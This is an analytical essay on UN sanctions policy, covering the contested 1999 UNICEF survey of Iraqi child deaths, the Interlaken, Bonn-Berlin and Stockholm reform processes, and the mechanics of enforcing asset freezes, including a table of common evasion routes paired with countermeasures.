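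Tim Dyson, a demographer at the London School of Economics, was at first the most thorough defender of the 1999 survey. In 2006 he called the idea of manipulation "far-fetched", because faking birth histories well enough to satisfy an expert panel would take considerable skill. He thought the 2004 survey was the faulty one. Its teams worked amid violence, with a questionnaire that took a median of 83 minutes, and its organisers were so worried about missing deaths that they interviewed every household again. They also left out the standard safeguard of asking a woman how many children she has had and how many are alive before asking about each one.

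Dyson's main argument was that rationing gave parents a reason to hide children's deaths. A family that reported a child's death lost that child's ration, so many parents presumably kept quiet. Mothers who had hidden a death from the ration office might also hide it from an interviewer. This would explain why the death rates in the 2004 survey were about 60 percent of UNICEF's for the 1980s but only 32 percent for 1991–98. He adjusted the 2004 rates upwards to match and estimated between 668,000 and 878,000 excess deaths for 1991–2003.

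The argument that mothers hid deaths in 2004 for fear of losing their food ration is hard to reconcile with the 1999 survey. Mothers depended on the ration then too, and their interviewers worked for the government that issued it, so fear should have kept them at least as silent as in 2004. Yet they reported far more deaths in 1999. Mothers would also have had to hide deaths in much the same way in the 2006 and 2011 surveys. After two more surveys had appeared, Dyson changed his mind in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009) and judged it probable that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 data. By 2017 he and Cetorelli considered this "beyond doubt".

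The Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ), a campaigning group, rejects that conclusion in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. It objects that UNICEF's own staff were responsible for the methods and analysis, that they were alert to manipulation, and that the panel approved their work. These points show that UNICEF acted in good faith, but they do not explain why the results match later surveys only in the north. The panel also had no independent national survey of the mid-1990s to compare the data with. GICJ also describes the half-million as "recorded deaths", but the figure is an estimate based on the difference between a death rate in a sample and an assumed trend.

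The defenders have a point that the evidence of fraud is indirect. UNICEF had not released the 1999 data by 2017, so outsiders could not check the survey answers for signs of tampering. The case for fraud rests instead on the mismatch with other surveys, the government's motive and the precedent in Baghdad. That is enough to reject the 1999 rates for the centre and south, but not to establish who changed the data or what they changed.

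Women in the 2004 survey seem to have left out many deaths from the 1980s and may have left out some from the 1990s. The 2006 survey gives 49 deaths per 1,000 for the period 10 to 14 years earlier, and the Iraq Family Health Survey gives 56 for the centre and south. The true rate in the 1990s could therefore have been somewhat above 40, but no survey since 2003 puts it near 131.

### Blair and the 1999 figures

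Tony Blair, the British prime minister, used the 1999 survey to argue for war. In February 2003 he told a party conference that 135 of every 1,000 Iraqi children died before age five. The Foreign Office had warned his staff that there were no truly reliable figures, and that the Iraqi government had "helped" with the surveys. According to the Iraq Inquiry, an official passed him the numbers without the warning.

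Blair cited child mortality figures again in January 2010, when Sir John Chilcot, the inquiry's chairman, asked him whether the invasion had been good for Iraqis. Blair answered that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 before the war to 40, which meant that some 50,000 children were alive because Saddam Hussein was gone. He had taken the first figure from the 1999 survey and the second from a different source. The UN's consistent series shows a fall from 42 in 2003 to 37 in 2010. Saddam Hussein's government had wanted a high figure in order to end the sanctions, and Blair was now using that figure to defend the invasion.

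### Excess deaths depend on the trend that would have been

*Excess deaths* are the deaths that occurred minus those that would have occurred without the embargo and the war. Nobody can observe the second number, so researchers estimate it, usually by assuming that mortality would have stayed at its late-1980s level or kept falling.

| Estimate | Period | Source of the actual rate | Excess deaths, level trend | Excess deaths, falling trend |
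|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team | Jan–Aug 1991 | Its 1991 survey | 46,900 | – |
| Independent Inquiry Committee's researchers | 1991–96 | Mainly the 1997 census | 45,000 | 68,000 |
| Garfield | Aug 1991–Mar 1998 | Statistical model | 100,000–227,000 | – |
| Blacker and colleagues | 1991–98 | 1999 survey | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Dyson | 1991–2003 | 1999 survey and adjusted 2004 survey | 668,000 | 878,000 |

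In Dyson's calculation, the choice of trend changes the estimated death toll by 210,000 children. The choice of data matters even more. The inquiry's researchers found only about a 10 percent rise in mortality, and had already suggested in 2005 that somebody might have tampered with the 1999 survey. Their census data were weak too. In 1997, 3.5 percent of married women left the question about surviving children blank, up from 1.5 percent in 1987, and the researchers assumed that most of them had lost no children. Dyson objected that these might be the women whose children had died.

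If the later surveys are right and child mortality stayed roughly flat, the number of excess deaths is small only if mortality would otherwise have stayed flat too, rather than fallen. Emersberger, a critic of the sanctions, made this point to Spagat after accepting for the sake of argument that mortality never jumped. Saudi Arabia's rate fell from 44 per 1,000 in 1991 to 26 in 1998, while Iraq's barely moved. He calculated that if Iraq had kept pace, more than 100,000 fewer children would have died between about 1990 and 2002.

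Spagat replied that Iraq had been falling behind before the embargo. Its child mortality rate fell from 69 to 46 during the 1980s, while Saudi Arabia's fell from 89 to 43. Emersberger answered that Iraq had spent most of that decade at war with Iran, and that even continuing that slow fall in mortality would have saved about 100,000 children by 2002.

Some loss of this kind seems likely, and 100,000 is a reasonable illustration of its size. The embargo can account for only part of it, because Iraq also went through the Gulf War, the uprisings and Saddam Hussein's rule. Dyson and Cetorelli found no great improvement after 2003, when the sanctions had ended but the violence continued.

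### The hardship that is well supported

There is evidence independent of the 1999 survey that the embargo hurt ordinary Iraqis. Graham-Brown reported that by 1993 Iraq's national income had fallen to an estimated one-fifth or less of its 1979 value, and the purchasing power of wages collapsed most in the centre and south. The food ration supplied about 1,300 kilocalories per person per day in 1991 and 1,100 in 1995, with perhaps another 500 from markets and other sources. Before the embargo, Iraqis had about 3,300 in total.

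Clean water also became scarce. Baghdad's supply fell from 330 litres a day in 1989 to about 150 in 2003, according to Hans von Sponeck, who once ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq. The 1991 bombing had destroyed 18 of the country's 20 power plants and disabled pumping stations, and untreated sewage ran into rivers that people drank from. In August 1999 the sanctions committee was still holding up contracts worth about $500 million, many for electricity, water and sanitation.

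Conditions like these made it easy to believe that child deaths had doubled. It is less clear why they did not. Dyson and Cetorelli suggest that rationing and the government's growing skill at evading the embargo probably helped. Rationing may also have done some harm, because it supplied infant formula, which mothers had to mix with often contaminated water.

The Security Council's humanitarian panel reviewed conditions in Iraq in March 1999, five months before UNICEF published its survey. The panel accepted that outside factors did not explain all the suffering, but concluded that Iraqis would not have been so deprived without the Council's long-running sanctions and the effects of war.

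## The Interlaken, Bonn-Berlin and Stockholm meetings

Switzerland held its first two expert seminars on targeting financial sanctions in Interlaken on 17–19 March 1998 and 29–31 March 1999, according to a document list from SECO. UNICEF released its disputed survey of Iraqi child deaths in August 1999, so the survey may have strengthened the case for reform but cannot have started the work. The initial pressure for reform came from earlier reports about Iraq and from embargoes on other countries.

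### Complaints from Iraq, Haiti and Burundi

By mid-1996 the claim that half a million Iraqi children had died was already famous. The political scientist Daniel Drezner recounts in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011) that successive UN Secretaries-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali and Kofi Annan called sanctions a "blunt instrument".

Haiti gave critics a second example. In May 1994 the Council extended its sanctions there to nearly all trade, to restore democracy by forcing out a military junta that had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. In *Can Sanctions be Smarter* (1999), Van Brabant summarises what speakers told a London conference in December 1998 about the results. The junta took control of smuggling and the black market and profited from both. Public transport broke down, so teachers could not reach their schools every day. Foreign donors sent relief only through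 charities and churches and withdrew help from local councils and the parliament, although the elected members were still in office. The embargo therefore weakened the institutions that Haiti would need once democracy was restored.

Neighbouring states had put embargoes on Burundi in 1996 and Sierra Leone in 1997, and the London speakers raised similar complaints about both.

In February 1997 the UN's humanitarian department predicted that a proposed ban on Sudan's flights would cause serious harm, and partly for that reason the Security Council never put the ban into effect. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001), in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, count the department's report as the first humanitarian assessment report on UN sanctions.

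Economists, meanwhile, had been working out why an embargo might help a dictator. From 1988 William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg studied how sanctions divide gains and losses among groups inside a country. If a ruler can steer the gains to key supporters, a large national loss may put little pressure on the government. Iraq's rulers rewarded supporters this way when they handed out dollars and tyres at official prices. In 1997, before the Interlaken seminars began, the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner concluded that financial sanctions were more likely than broad trade bans to put pressure on a regime's key supporters.

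Participants at the London conference concluded that humanitarian aid could not make up for the damage of a trade embargo. Exemptions let in particular goods, but they could not replace the jobs and income that a whole economy had lost. The participants also discussed whether financial sanctions could replace an embargo, but reached no conclusion. Van Brabant noted that some people used "smart" to mean a sanction that hurt the elite and spared everyone else, while others meant one that hurt more. Nobody yet knew whether a single sanction could do both.

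Some of the financial experts in London doubted that governments could freeze the money of individuals, since a leader like Saddam Hussein would never keep assets in his own name. Instead, they discussed freezing the foreign assets of the state, and perhaps of all its nationals, and then releasing the money of people, such as students abroad, who could show that they did not support the regime. This would have put the burden of proof on ordinary citizens, who also bore the hardship of the embargo.

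### Three governments, three rounds

| | Interlaken | Bonn-Berlin | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Switzerland | Germany | Sweden |
| Expert meetings | 1998–99 | 1999–2000 | 2002 |
| Subject | Financial sanctions | Arms embargoes, travel bans and flight bans | Carrying out and monitoring targeted sanctions of every kind |
| Research partner | Watson Institute, Brown University | Bonn International Center for Conversion | Uppsala University |
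| Main product | Manual, 2001 | Model resolutions with commentary, 2001 | Guidelines, 2003 |

### Interlaken: writing rules that a bank can follow

Switzerland was not yet a UN member and applied UN sanctions voluntarily, but it was a major financial centre and its government knew how banks moved money. Jenö Staehelin, the Swiss observer at the UN, told the UN Security Council's *4394th meeting* (2001) that officials from governments, regional bodies, central banks and the UN Secretariat had met private bankers and academics in Interlaken and New York to examine whether targeted financial sanctions were feasible. American banks also helped governments develop software for enforcing such sanctions, though sometimes reluctantly, according to Cortright and his co-authors.

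Much of the difficulty came from the wording of resolutions. Council members reach political compromises that often leave a resolution's scope vague. A bank that refuses a customer's payment is usually breaking a contract, so it needs a law that clearly requires it to refuse. If the resolution is vague, one country's banks may block a payment that another country's banks let through.

The participants therefore drafted standard clauses and definitions that Council members could copy into a resolution. They also outlined the national law a state would need to carry out the resolution, and concluded that the UN needed more staff and expertise to run financial sanctions.

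UN sanctions lists did not always give banks enough detail to search their accounts for a listed person. Sue Eckert, a sanctions scholar, told Canadian parliamentarians that the UN had once listed a man as "Big Freddy", with no other identifying detail except his country, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

The Swiss government then commissioned the Watson Institute to do further research and write a handbook, *Targeted Financial Sanctions*. Thomas Biersteker, a professor there, coordinated it. In a 1999 report reproduced by Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, the Secretary-General had written that the seminars had established that such sanctions were technically feasible, but that their efficacy "remains to be tested".

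The Council began freezing the assets of particular people and entities before the manual came out. In earlier cases, including Iraq and Libya, it had frozen only government assets. It extended freezes to members of Haiti's junta in 1994, and later to UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, and the Taliban in Afghanistan. By October 2001 UN monitors were using some of the Interlaken recommendations to trace UNITA's money.

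### Bonn-Berlin: arms, travel and flights

In 1998 Germany offered to continue the work Switzerland had begun. It gave the task to the Bonn International Center for Conversion, a research institute that studies how to put military resources to civilian use, and involved non-governmental organisations from the start. The German organisers chose arms embargoes and travel bans because governments can aim them at the people responsible for a conflict. But Brzoska (2001), in *Design and Implementation of Arms Embargoes and Travel and Aviation Related Sanctions*, conceded that the record of these measures was not very good and that they often had little or no visible effect on the target.

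The first seminar, in Bonn in November 1999, examined why arms embargoes and travel bans were hard to enforce. Countries bordering a war often could not control their frontiers, and several arms-exporting states could not control their manufacturers and middlemen. Most weapons in these wars were small and easy to smuggle. Governments also disagreed about whom a travel ban covered and who deserved an exemption.

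Some participants wanted extensive monitoring systems, major UN reform and penalties for states that broke an embargo. The seminar set aside most of these ideas as too expensive or too political, and chose technical proposals that officials could use immediately. Four working groups developed these proposals in 2000. Former chairs of UN sanctions committees led three of the groups, and a disarmament ambassador led the fourth. In December 2000, specialists from 28 countries, including every member of the Security Council, reviewed the drafts in Berlin. All the working-group members took part in a private capacity, and the chairs settled some disagreements, so the final texts do not commit any government.

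The main products were three model Security Council resolutions, with commentaries that the working groups sometimes debated more fiercely than the resolutions themselves.

- **Arms embargoes.** The model text standardises what an embargo covers and extends it to brokers, who arrange arms sales without necessarily handling the weapons. It also asks states to confiscate the income from breaking an embargo. The group wanted a common list of banned goods but could not agree on one. The existing lists came from the European Union and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, and some participants objected to making every UN member follow a list that only a few had written.
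- **Travel bans.** The group chose a ban on travel over a ban on visas, because it would apply more widely. The members disagreed over whether to include relatives. A minister's children have no part in his decisions, but stopping their trips abroad might influence him. They also considered what should happen to a listed person who is already in another country when the ban begins.
- **Flight bans.** The model text gives a sanctions committee a role in running the ban and provides for regular review. Brzoska cautioned that flight bans may not spare the general population, unlike most arms embargoes and travel bans.

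The argument over relatives shows how the desire for more pressure can override targeting. Listing a minister's daughter might make the sanction more effective, but it also punishes someone who had no part in the decisions, which was the complaint against the embargo.

Other chapters deal with national laws, customs checks and lists of arms brokers, and recommend offices near a conflict to help neighbouring states enforce an embargo. Better wording alone would not have helped much with enforcement. Hans Dahlgren, Sweden's state secretary for foreign affairs and a former chair of the committee on Sierra Leone, remembered standing on that country's border with Guinea and seeing that smugglers could get round the oil embargo by taking another road through the jungle.

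### The Council meets after 11 September

Switzerland and Germany presented their handbooks to the Security Council on 22 October 2001, six weeks after the 11 September attacks. On 28 September the Council had adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze the funds of people who commit or assist terrorist acts.

The resolution changed the purpose of freezes. The Interlaken seminars had considered freezing the assets of what Ibrahima Fall, the UN official who briefed the Council, called "decision-making elites". Those freezes were meant mainly to coerce the elites, and the Council could lift them when the elites complied. A freeze on a terrorist group is meant to constrain it. It succeeds if the money never reaches the attackers, whether or not anyone changes his mind, and it has no natural end. Governments could therefore welcome the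 Interlaken manual without evidence that freezes alter policy.

Most of the speakers welcomed it. Jean-David Levitte, the French ambassador, thought it would be immediately useful against Osama bin Laden and his associates. Britain's delegate, speaking for the new Counter-Terrorism Committee, which Britain chaired, promised to study both handbooks for lessons. Staehelin pointed out that tracing the real owner of an account would help enforce resolution 1373 as well as ordinary sanctions. But he also told the Council that financial measures were "not sufficient alone" to make governments change their behaviour.

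When the UN Security Council's *4394th meeting* resumed on 25 October, several delegates criticised the past decade's sanctions. Mauritius called the overall success rate of sanctions "paltry", and Mali's ambassador said that they had rarely achieved their goals despite causing great suffering. The American delegate disagreed, saying that sanctions had often influenced behaviour. He asked what the Council could do when a dictator held his own people hostage, and added that not imposing sanctions could have humanitarian consequences too.

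The delegates agreed more readily on targeting than on who should be able to end a sanction. A Council working group had circulated a draft report on sanctions reform in February 2001, but the members could not agree to adopt it. One dispute was over time limits. Any permanent member can prolong a sanction that has no expiry date by vetoing a resolution to lift it, as the United States or Britain could with the embargo on Iraq. With a time limit, any permanent member can instead end the sanction by vetoing its renewal. France favoured time limits, while the United States argued that a target would simply wait for the sanction to lapse. The Council had already begun to set twelve-month limits case by case, starting with an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000.

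France also wanted a permanent body to replace the separate expert panels for each country. Levitte said the panels kept investigating the same smugglers, and some experts had changed their travel plans to avoid arriving just after colleagues from another panel. Ukraine and Norway were sympathetic, but the meeting ended without a decision on either proposal.

Iraq remained under its embargo all this time. The American delegate complained that other members had blocked a new approach, evidently the British and American "smart sanctions" plan. On 29 November the Council approved resolution 1382, which made important changes to the Iraq sanctions, according to *Sanctions applied by the European Union*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

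### Stockholm: getting states to carry sanctions out

At the October meeting, Sweden had announced a third round, on how governments put sanctions into effect. *Making Targeted Sanctions Effective* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2003), edited at Uppsala University, presents the results. The process involved 123 people from 35 countries, including officials, academics, private-sector experts and NGO staff. Meetings were held in Sweden, New York and Brussels.

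Participants treated a sanction as a series of steps, from the Security Council to the bank clerk or border guard who enforces it. Failure at any step can make the whole sanction useless, because a listed person has no reason to change course until his own account, travel or business suffers. Three working groups each covered part of the process.

1. The UN group, under Colombia's Andrés Franco, wanted sanctions committees and their expert panels to share information and follow up on reported violations. It proposed a database at the UN Secretariat, whose sanctions staff at the time numbered only about a dozen professionals. Participants generally preferred improving the existing offices to creating new ones.
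2. The group on national governments drafted a model law, in one version for common-law countries and another for civil-law countries. It also proposed training for police, customs officers and financial regulators.
3. The group on targeting looked at how to choose and identify targets, how to remove them from a list, and how to counter the usual ways of evading each type of sanction.

The guidelines also suggest that the Council could first list a few people, then add names or measures if they do not comply. This would give targets a reason to comply early, but the Council had rarely tried it.

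Many of the ideas came from the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which had contacts in every member state, collected regular reports from governments and helped weaker states build up their enforcement. Wallensteen and his co-editors recommended similar practices for sanctions, but they acknowledged that the committee had unprecedented political support after 11 September, which sanctions committees usually lacked and could not gain by copying its forms and procedures.

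The guidelines were not binding. According to Uppsala University's *The Stockholm Process*, the Council's president, Ambassador Tafrov of Bulgaria, said that members of the Council's working group found the ideas from all three rounds very useful. Germany and Sweden later joined Australia, Finland and Greece in sponsoring a High Level Review of UN Sanctions, which also worked through three groups, according to a compendium prepared by Eckert, Rickard-Martin and Carisch.

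### Why governments took up the idea

Drezner argues that targeted sanctions spread because they solved political problems for the governments imposing them. The embargo on Iraq had been among the most costly sanctions ever imposed, but it had not visibly made Saddam Hussein give in. It had also led to corruption and brought worldwide blame on the United States and the UN.

Targeted sanctions appealed to all the groups that had quarrelled over Iraq. Russia, China and France, which had been unable to change an embargo once the Council had approved it, could now cooperate with Washington without losing profitable trade. The United States and Britain could go on using sanctions. Humanitarian and human rights groups could support action against an abusive government without harming its poorest citizens. Drezner calls targeted sanctions a "focal point", a solution that parties with different interests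 can all accept. They were also politically convenient, because a government could show that it was "doing something" about a crisis and, since the sanctions barely disturbed trade, leave them in place for years.

The October 2001 debate partly supports his view. Jamaica's ambassador said that the Council had moved to targeted sanctions partly in response to criticism and partly because many members no longer accepted comprehensive ones. Singapore's delegate wanted to stop what she described as a ten-year slide in the UN's credibility over sanctions. Both were talking about harm to civilians as well as the Council's reputation, and a government can want to spare civilians and escape blame at the same time. Which motive mattered more cannot be inferred from the Council's adoption of targeted sanctions.

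Arms embargoes offer better evidence for Drezner's view. He cites later research by Brzoska, who found that embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time, yet the governments imposing them became more satisfied with them. Governments that cared mainly about changing the target's policy should have become less satisfied. But some governments may have valued the embargoes for limiting the supply of weapons, and Brzoska found that embargoes had become better at that.

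### The defenders' case

David Cortright and George Lopez, who had studied sanctions throughout the 1990s, made the case for reform in Paris in November 2001, in a paper they wrote with Linda Gerber. They reviewed the fourteen cases in which the UN had imposed sanctions since 1990 and found that no targeted sanction had caused serious humanitarian harm, which had been the main complaint about the sanctions on Iraq.

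They counted a case as a partial success if sanctions brought some compliance, contributed to a negotiated settlement or weakened an abusive regime's military power. Three of the four comprehensive or nearly comprehensive cases met this standard (Iraq, Yugoslavia and Angola, but not Haiti), compared with only two of the ten targeted cases (Libya and Cambodia). Excluding the five cases in which the Council imposed only an arms embargo, two of the five remaining targeted cases were partial successes. They called it "the obvious conclusion" that comprehensive sanctions work better.

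They still preferred targeted sanctions because they saw sanctions as a way to start bargaining. On this view, a sanction only has to cause enough discomfort to make negotiation attractive, and much of its influence comes from the offer to lift it. A targeted sanction also makes it harder for leaders to blame foreigners for their people's hardship. The authors thought the poor results partly reflected weak enforcement, and that some recent sanctions might yet succeed.

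Fourteen cases are too few to settle the matter, and the scoring is generous. Iraq counts as a success partly because the sanctions kept it from rebuilding its army, although it obstructed weapons inspectors for years. If Iraq were counted as a failure, the score for comprehensive sanctions would fall to two out of four. The broadest sanctions were also often the best enforced, which makes it hard to separate the effects of scope and enforcement. The Council may have needed wider sanctions, or only better enforcement of the narrow ones. The three rounds of meetings were based on the assumption that enforcement was the problem.

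### What nobody tested

None of the three rounds tried to find out whether targeted sanctions change policy. The Interlaken participants asked whether governments and banks could carry out a freeze. Bankers and lawyers can answer that question, but not whether a minister whose account is frozen will withdraw his troops. The Bonn seminar deliberately concentrated on technical questions. Wallensteen and his co-editors stated that their Stockholm report "does not attempt to analyze the record of success and failure". They proposed that targets are more likely to comply when states enforce sanctions better, but they left this as a general proposition for others to apply and did not test it against cases.

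Testing whether asset freezes change a government's policy would have required data on how much listed people lost, whether the state compensated them, and whether they then pressed for a different policy. It would also have required comparable disputes in which nobody imposed a freeze. Participants in the meetings knew how to impose sanctions, but few came from the countries subject to them.

In the meantime, the Council continued to choose targeted measures over the kind of embargo it had put on Iraq, including when it sanctioned Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programmes, according to *Targeting Bad Apples or the Whole Barrel* (2021). Drezner warns that Iraq was an unusual case on which to base a general policy. An embargo can work through popular unrest, elite discontent or the fall of a government. Sanctions on the elite work only through elite discontent, so a ruler who keeps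 his supporters happy may withstand them.

In October 2009 Biersteker, who had coordinated the Interlaken manual, brought more than thirty scholars and officials to Geneva for a workshop on what UN targeted sanctions had achieved. He wrote it up in *Assessing the Effects and Effectiveness of UN Targeted Sanctions* (2009). Three years later the Targeted Sanctions Consortium observed that in twenty years nobody had comprehensively studied the impact and effectiveness of these sanctions. Drezner reports that at an academic conference in New Orleans in February 2010, many of the scholars who had designed targeted sanctions agreed that the policy results were mixed at best compared with those of comprehensive sanctions.

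## How an asset freeze works, from the list to the bank account

The designers of targeted sanctions never tested whether a freeze changes policy, but they worked out in detail what has to happen for one to take effect. The imaginary defence minister from earlier, who sent troops across a border, has $20 million in a foreign bank. He also has a $30 million trading company abroad, held through his cousin, and a house and farmland at home worth $10 million. A freeze on him has to pass through a UN committee, a national law and a bank's computer system before it stops any payments, and money can escape the freeze at every stage.

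The Security Council uses much the same wording for every freeze, according to Vogel's *Targeted Sanctions Against Economic Wrongdoing at the UN and EU Level*. The wording covers funds, economic resources and anything that other people hold for the listed party, and it forbids both direct and indirect payments to that party.

Wallensteen and colleagues advised sanctions committees to refer governments to the Interlaken definitions whenever a resolution left a term unclear. The EU now has its own guidance, which is not binding but explains regulations that are. In the Council of the European Union's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024), the main terms have these meanings:

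- *Freezing funds* means preventing anyone from moving, altering, using or dealing with them without permission.
- *Economic resources* are assets other than money that the owner could use to obtain money, goods or services, such as a building he could let.
- *Making available* covers any act that gives a listed person the power to dispose of an asset. Charging him the full market price is no defence.
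- *Ownership* of a company means holding at least half of it.
- *Control* means being able to direct a company or use its assets, whoever owns it on paper.

### Choosing the name

A government proposes the minister's name to the sanctions committee and attaches a *statement of case*, which explains how he meets the listing criteria and gives the evidence. The evidence may come from a panel of experts, a court or an intelligence agency. The committee decides by consensus, and if it cannot agree, the proposal may go to the Council.

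Each sanctions regime has its own criteria, and some are very broad. Buying oil from ISIL is enough to put someone on the counter-terrorism list. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Security Council extended the criteria to people who support armed groups through the illegal trade in gold or wildlife. The EU went further in Syria, where it could list any leading businessperson unless it had enough information that the person had no ties to the government.

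Choosing the people who matter takes knowledge of the country. Sue Eckert, in her testimony on openparliament.ca, warned against simply listing the head of the army or the head of state, and noted that the Council often acts in an emergency, with little time to plan. Wallensteen and his co-editors wanted officials to find out beforehand where targets keep their money, who manages it and how they move it.

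Such preparation can also tip off the target. If the minister hears that governments are studying his bank accounts, he can empty them before the committee meets. The Stockholm guidelines therefore suggest making the assessment shortly before or after the Council adopts its resolution. They also suggest that banks report a target's transactions for the six months before the freeze. These reports would show where the money went and who might be holding it, though they would not bring it back.

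Eckert described a blunter remedy that the Interlaken participants considered, called "freeze and release". Governments would freeze a wide range of assets at once and work out afterwards which to release. This is quicker than a careful investigation, but it harms people whose money is frozen by mistake, much as the London proposal to freeze the assets of all Iraqis abroad would have.

Suppose the Council spends three weeks negotiating over the minister, and newspapers report the talks. He moves $12 million to a bank in a country that does not enforce UN sanctions and leaves $8 million behind.

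### Identifying the right person

A bank cannot act on a list entry such as "Big Freddy" if it does not know who he is. Fuller entries also caused trouble in the early years. Banks told the Stockholm participants that they could not always distinguish first names from surnames, or titles from names. Some entries had no date of birth. If a customer had an additional first name not on the list, the bank had to guess whether he was the person listed.

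The EU now aims to publish a person's name in the original script and in a standard transliteration, along with aliases, sex, date and place of birth, nationality, address and passport number. For a company, it aims to give the place, date and number of registration. UN entries have improved too. The one in the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) has a reference number and a name in four parts, with the original script.

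Officials keep correcting entries after publishing them. The same committee changed 21 entries on one day in August, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026), so a bank that had checked its customers in July had to check them again. The UN Secretariat emails each update to governments, regional organisations and private firms, and publishes the whole list in a machine-readable format, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026).

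More detail makes mistakes rarer, but a bank can still freeze the money of someone who merely shares a listed person's name and date of birth. Under the EU guidance, that person should contact the bank or the national authority, which investigates. If the authority cannot settle a case involving a UN list, it can ask the sanctions committee and, through it, the government that proposed the name.

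The investigation can take time, and the person may need money for food in the meantime. The guidance gives the example of a refugee who needs a bank account to receive welfare payments. It recommends letting such a person open an account, treating the money in it as frozen and releasing enough for basic needs. Otherwise an innocent person would be worse off than a listed one, who has a right to apply for living costs.

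### From the UN list to the bank

The Security Council's orders bind states, so each state needs a law that binds its banks. In the EU a freezing regulation applies directly in every member country, although each country sets its own penalties for breaking it. Other countries rely on national legislation.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body, sets standards for these laws. In the text published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, *Recommendation 6* requires countries to freeze terrorists' assets without delay, and *Recommendation 7* applies the same duty to people listed over weapons of mass destruction. Countries are also supposed to act without prior notice, so that owners cannot move their money first. The recommendations are not legally binding, but countries assess one another's compliance, and these reviews have covered more than 195 jurisdictions, according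 to the United Nations' *Ensuring Respect for Human Rights While Taking Measures to Counter the Financing* (2025).

A country can pass a sanctions law and still lack trained bank supervisors or honest officials. Wallensteen and his co-editors complained that nobody had helped some important states even when they plainly could not enforce sanctions. They recommended training, work against corruption, and possible sanctions on states that deliberately refuse to enforce them. A weak state does more damage to an asset freeze than to an oil embargo, because a targeted minister can move his whole fortune there in an afternoon.

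Once the law applies, the bank compares its customers and their payments with the list. The freeze overrides the bank's contract with the minister, even if he signed it years before. Under EU rules, a bank that freezes an account in good faith and without negligence is not liable to the customer if the freeze turns out to be wrong, but it may face penalties if it lets a forbidden payment through. That gives banks a reason to refuse customers they have doubts about, which helps explain de-risking.

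### What the bank does with the money

The bank blocks the minister's $8 million and reports his name, the account number and the amount to the national authority. It also has to report attempts to pay him and any sign that someone is evading the freeze. Wallensteen and his co-editors wanted states to pass these figures to the Council so that there would be a full list of frozen assets.

The minister still owns the money. SECO's *FAQ Interpretation of articles of UKRO* (2026), on Switzerland's sanctions over Ukraine, allows banks to add interest to a frozen account and deduct their usual fees. But nobody may manage the investments, so he cannot sell falling shares without permission. Under EU rules, a company that already owed him money can pay it into the frozen account, where it is frozen too, but anyone making a new payment needs permission first.

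The rules for property abroad are different. If the minister owned a villa in the EU, he could still live in it unless a travel ban kept him out. He could drive his car, and the electricity company could supply him. He would need permission to rent out the villa or run the car as a taxi, because he would be using them to earn income. The EU freezes such assets to stop people using them in place of money, and its guidance describes preventing personal use as "neither desirable nor intended". An official who judged the pressure on the minister by the value of his frozen villa would therefore overestimate it.

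The minister can also apply for money to live on. UN freezes have exceptions for basic expenses, including food, rent, medical treatment and legal fees. According to the UN Security Council's guidance on exemptions, a government that wants to release money for these expenses notifies the sanctions committee and goes ahead unless the committee decides against it. Extraordinary expenses can require the committee's prior approval. A separate exception covers aid agencies.

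### Money in other people's names

The cousin's company is a harder case because the cousin is its only registered shareholder, so on paper the minister owns none of it. The bank, or more often an investigator, has to find out who really runs it.

The 50 percent rule is simple to apply when the share register is accurate. If one listed person holds 30 percent of a company and another holds 25, the EU adds the stakes together and in principle treats them as owning the company. The EU also checks whether a listed person controls a company when the stake is below the threshold. Someone with 40 percent may have control if the other shareholders have 10 percent each, for example because he can appoint most of the directors. If he meets any of the control criteria, the EU presumes that he controls the company, but the company can rebut this.

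The EU guidance also describes signs that a sale was a sham. The buyer may be a relative or former employee, the price may be oddly low, or the seller may be able to buy the company back on easy terms. The sale may have taken place just before the listing, or the company may be part of a needlessly complex structure of trusts and shell companies. Even the sale of a few shares can be suspicious if it reduces the listed person's stake from 51 percent to 49.

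If the cousin paid $1 million for the $30 million company two months before the listing, and still phones the minister before signing anything, the authorities would have good grounds to freeze the company's accounts and to treat a payment to it as an indirect payment to the minister. Swiss law covers the same kind of company even if it is not on the list, which Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) calls "indirect designation". If the cousin had paid a fair price and made his own decisions, the freeze should not apply to him.

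A bank rarely has enough evidence to tell these cases apart. In one Swiss case, a bank froze money sent to an account in the name of a man's son-in-law and reported it to the government in April 2022. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed that a "reduced standard of proof" applies to such reports, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), so a bank does not have to prove who owns the money before reporting it.

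The EU rules also cover money that a listed person doesn't own but can lawfully dispose of. If the minister has power of attorney over a friend's account, or manages his young daughter's savings, the bank freezes that money too. It also freezes the whole of an account he shares with his wife, and she then has to apply to have her share released.

Anti-money-laundering checks help with some of this, but they are designed to catch unknown people with criminal money. The minister is well known, and his money may be legal until the day he is listed. Wallensteen and his co-editors identified eight ways in which targets escape, along with general countermeasures, which match up roughly as follows.

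| Way of escaping a freeze | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing cash beforehand | Act fast, and have banks report the previous six months |
| Buying property, shares, gems or gold | Watch for a move into commodities such as diamonds |
| Moving money to a country that does not enforce sanctions | Help weak states, and consider penalties for unwilling ones |
| Giving money to relatives | Identify associates before the listing |
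| Using agents or paid consultants | Identify the target's financial managers, and combine the freeze with a travel ban |
| Setting up front companies or false charities | Share information among banks, regulators and states, and update the list |
| Using couriers or informal transfer networks | Aim sanctions at the networks the target really uses |
| Using state funds that the leader controls | Identify the funds he can draw on, as part of the profile |

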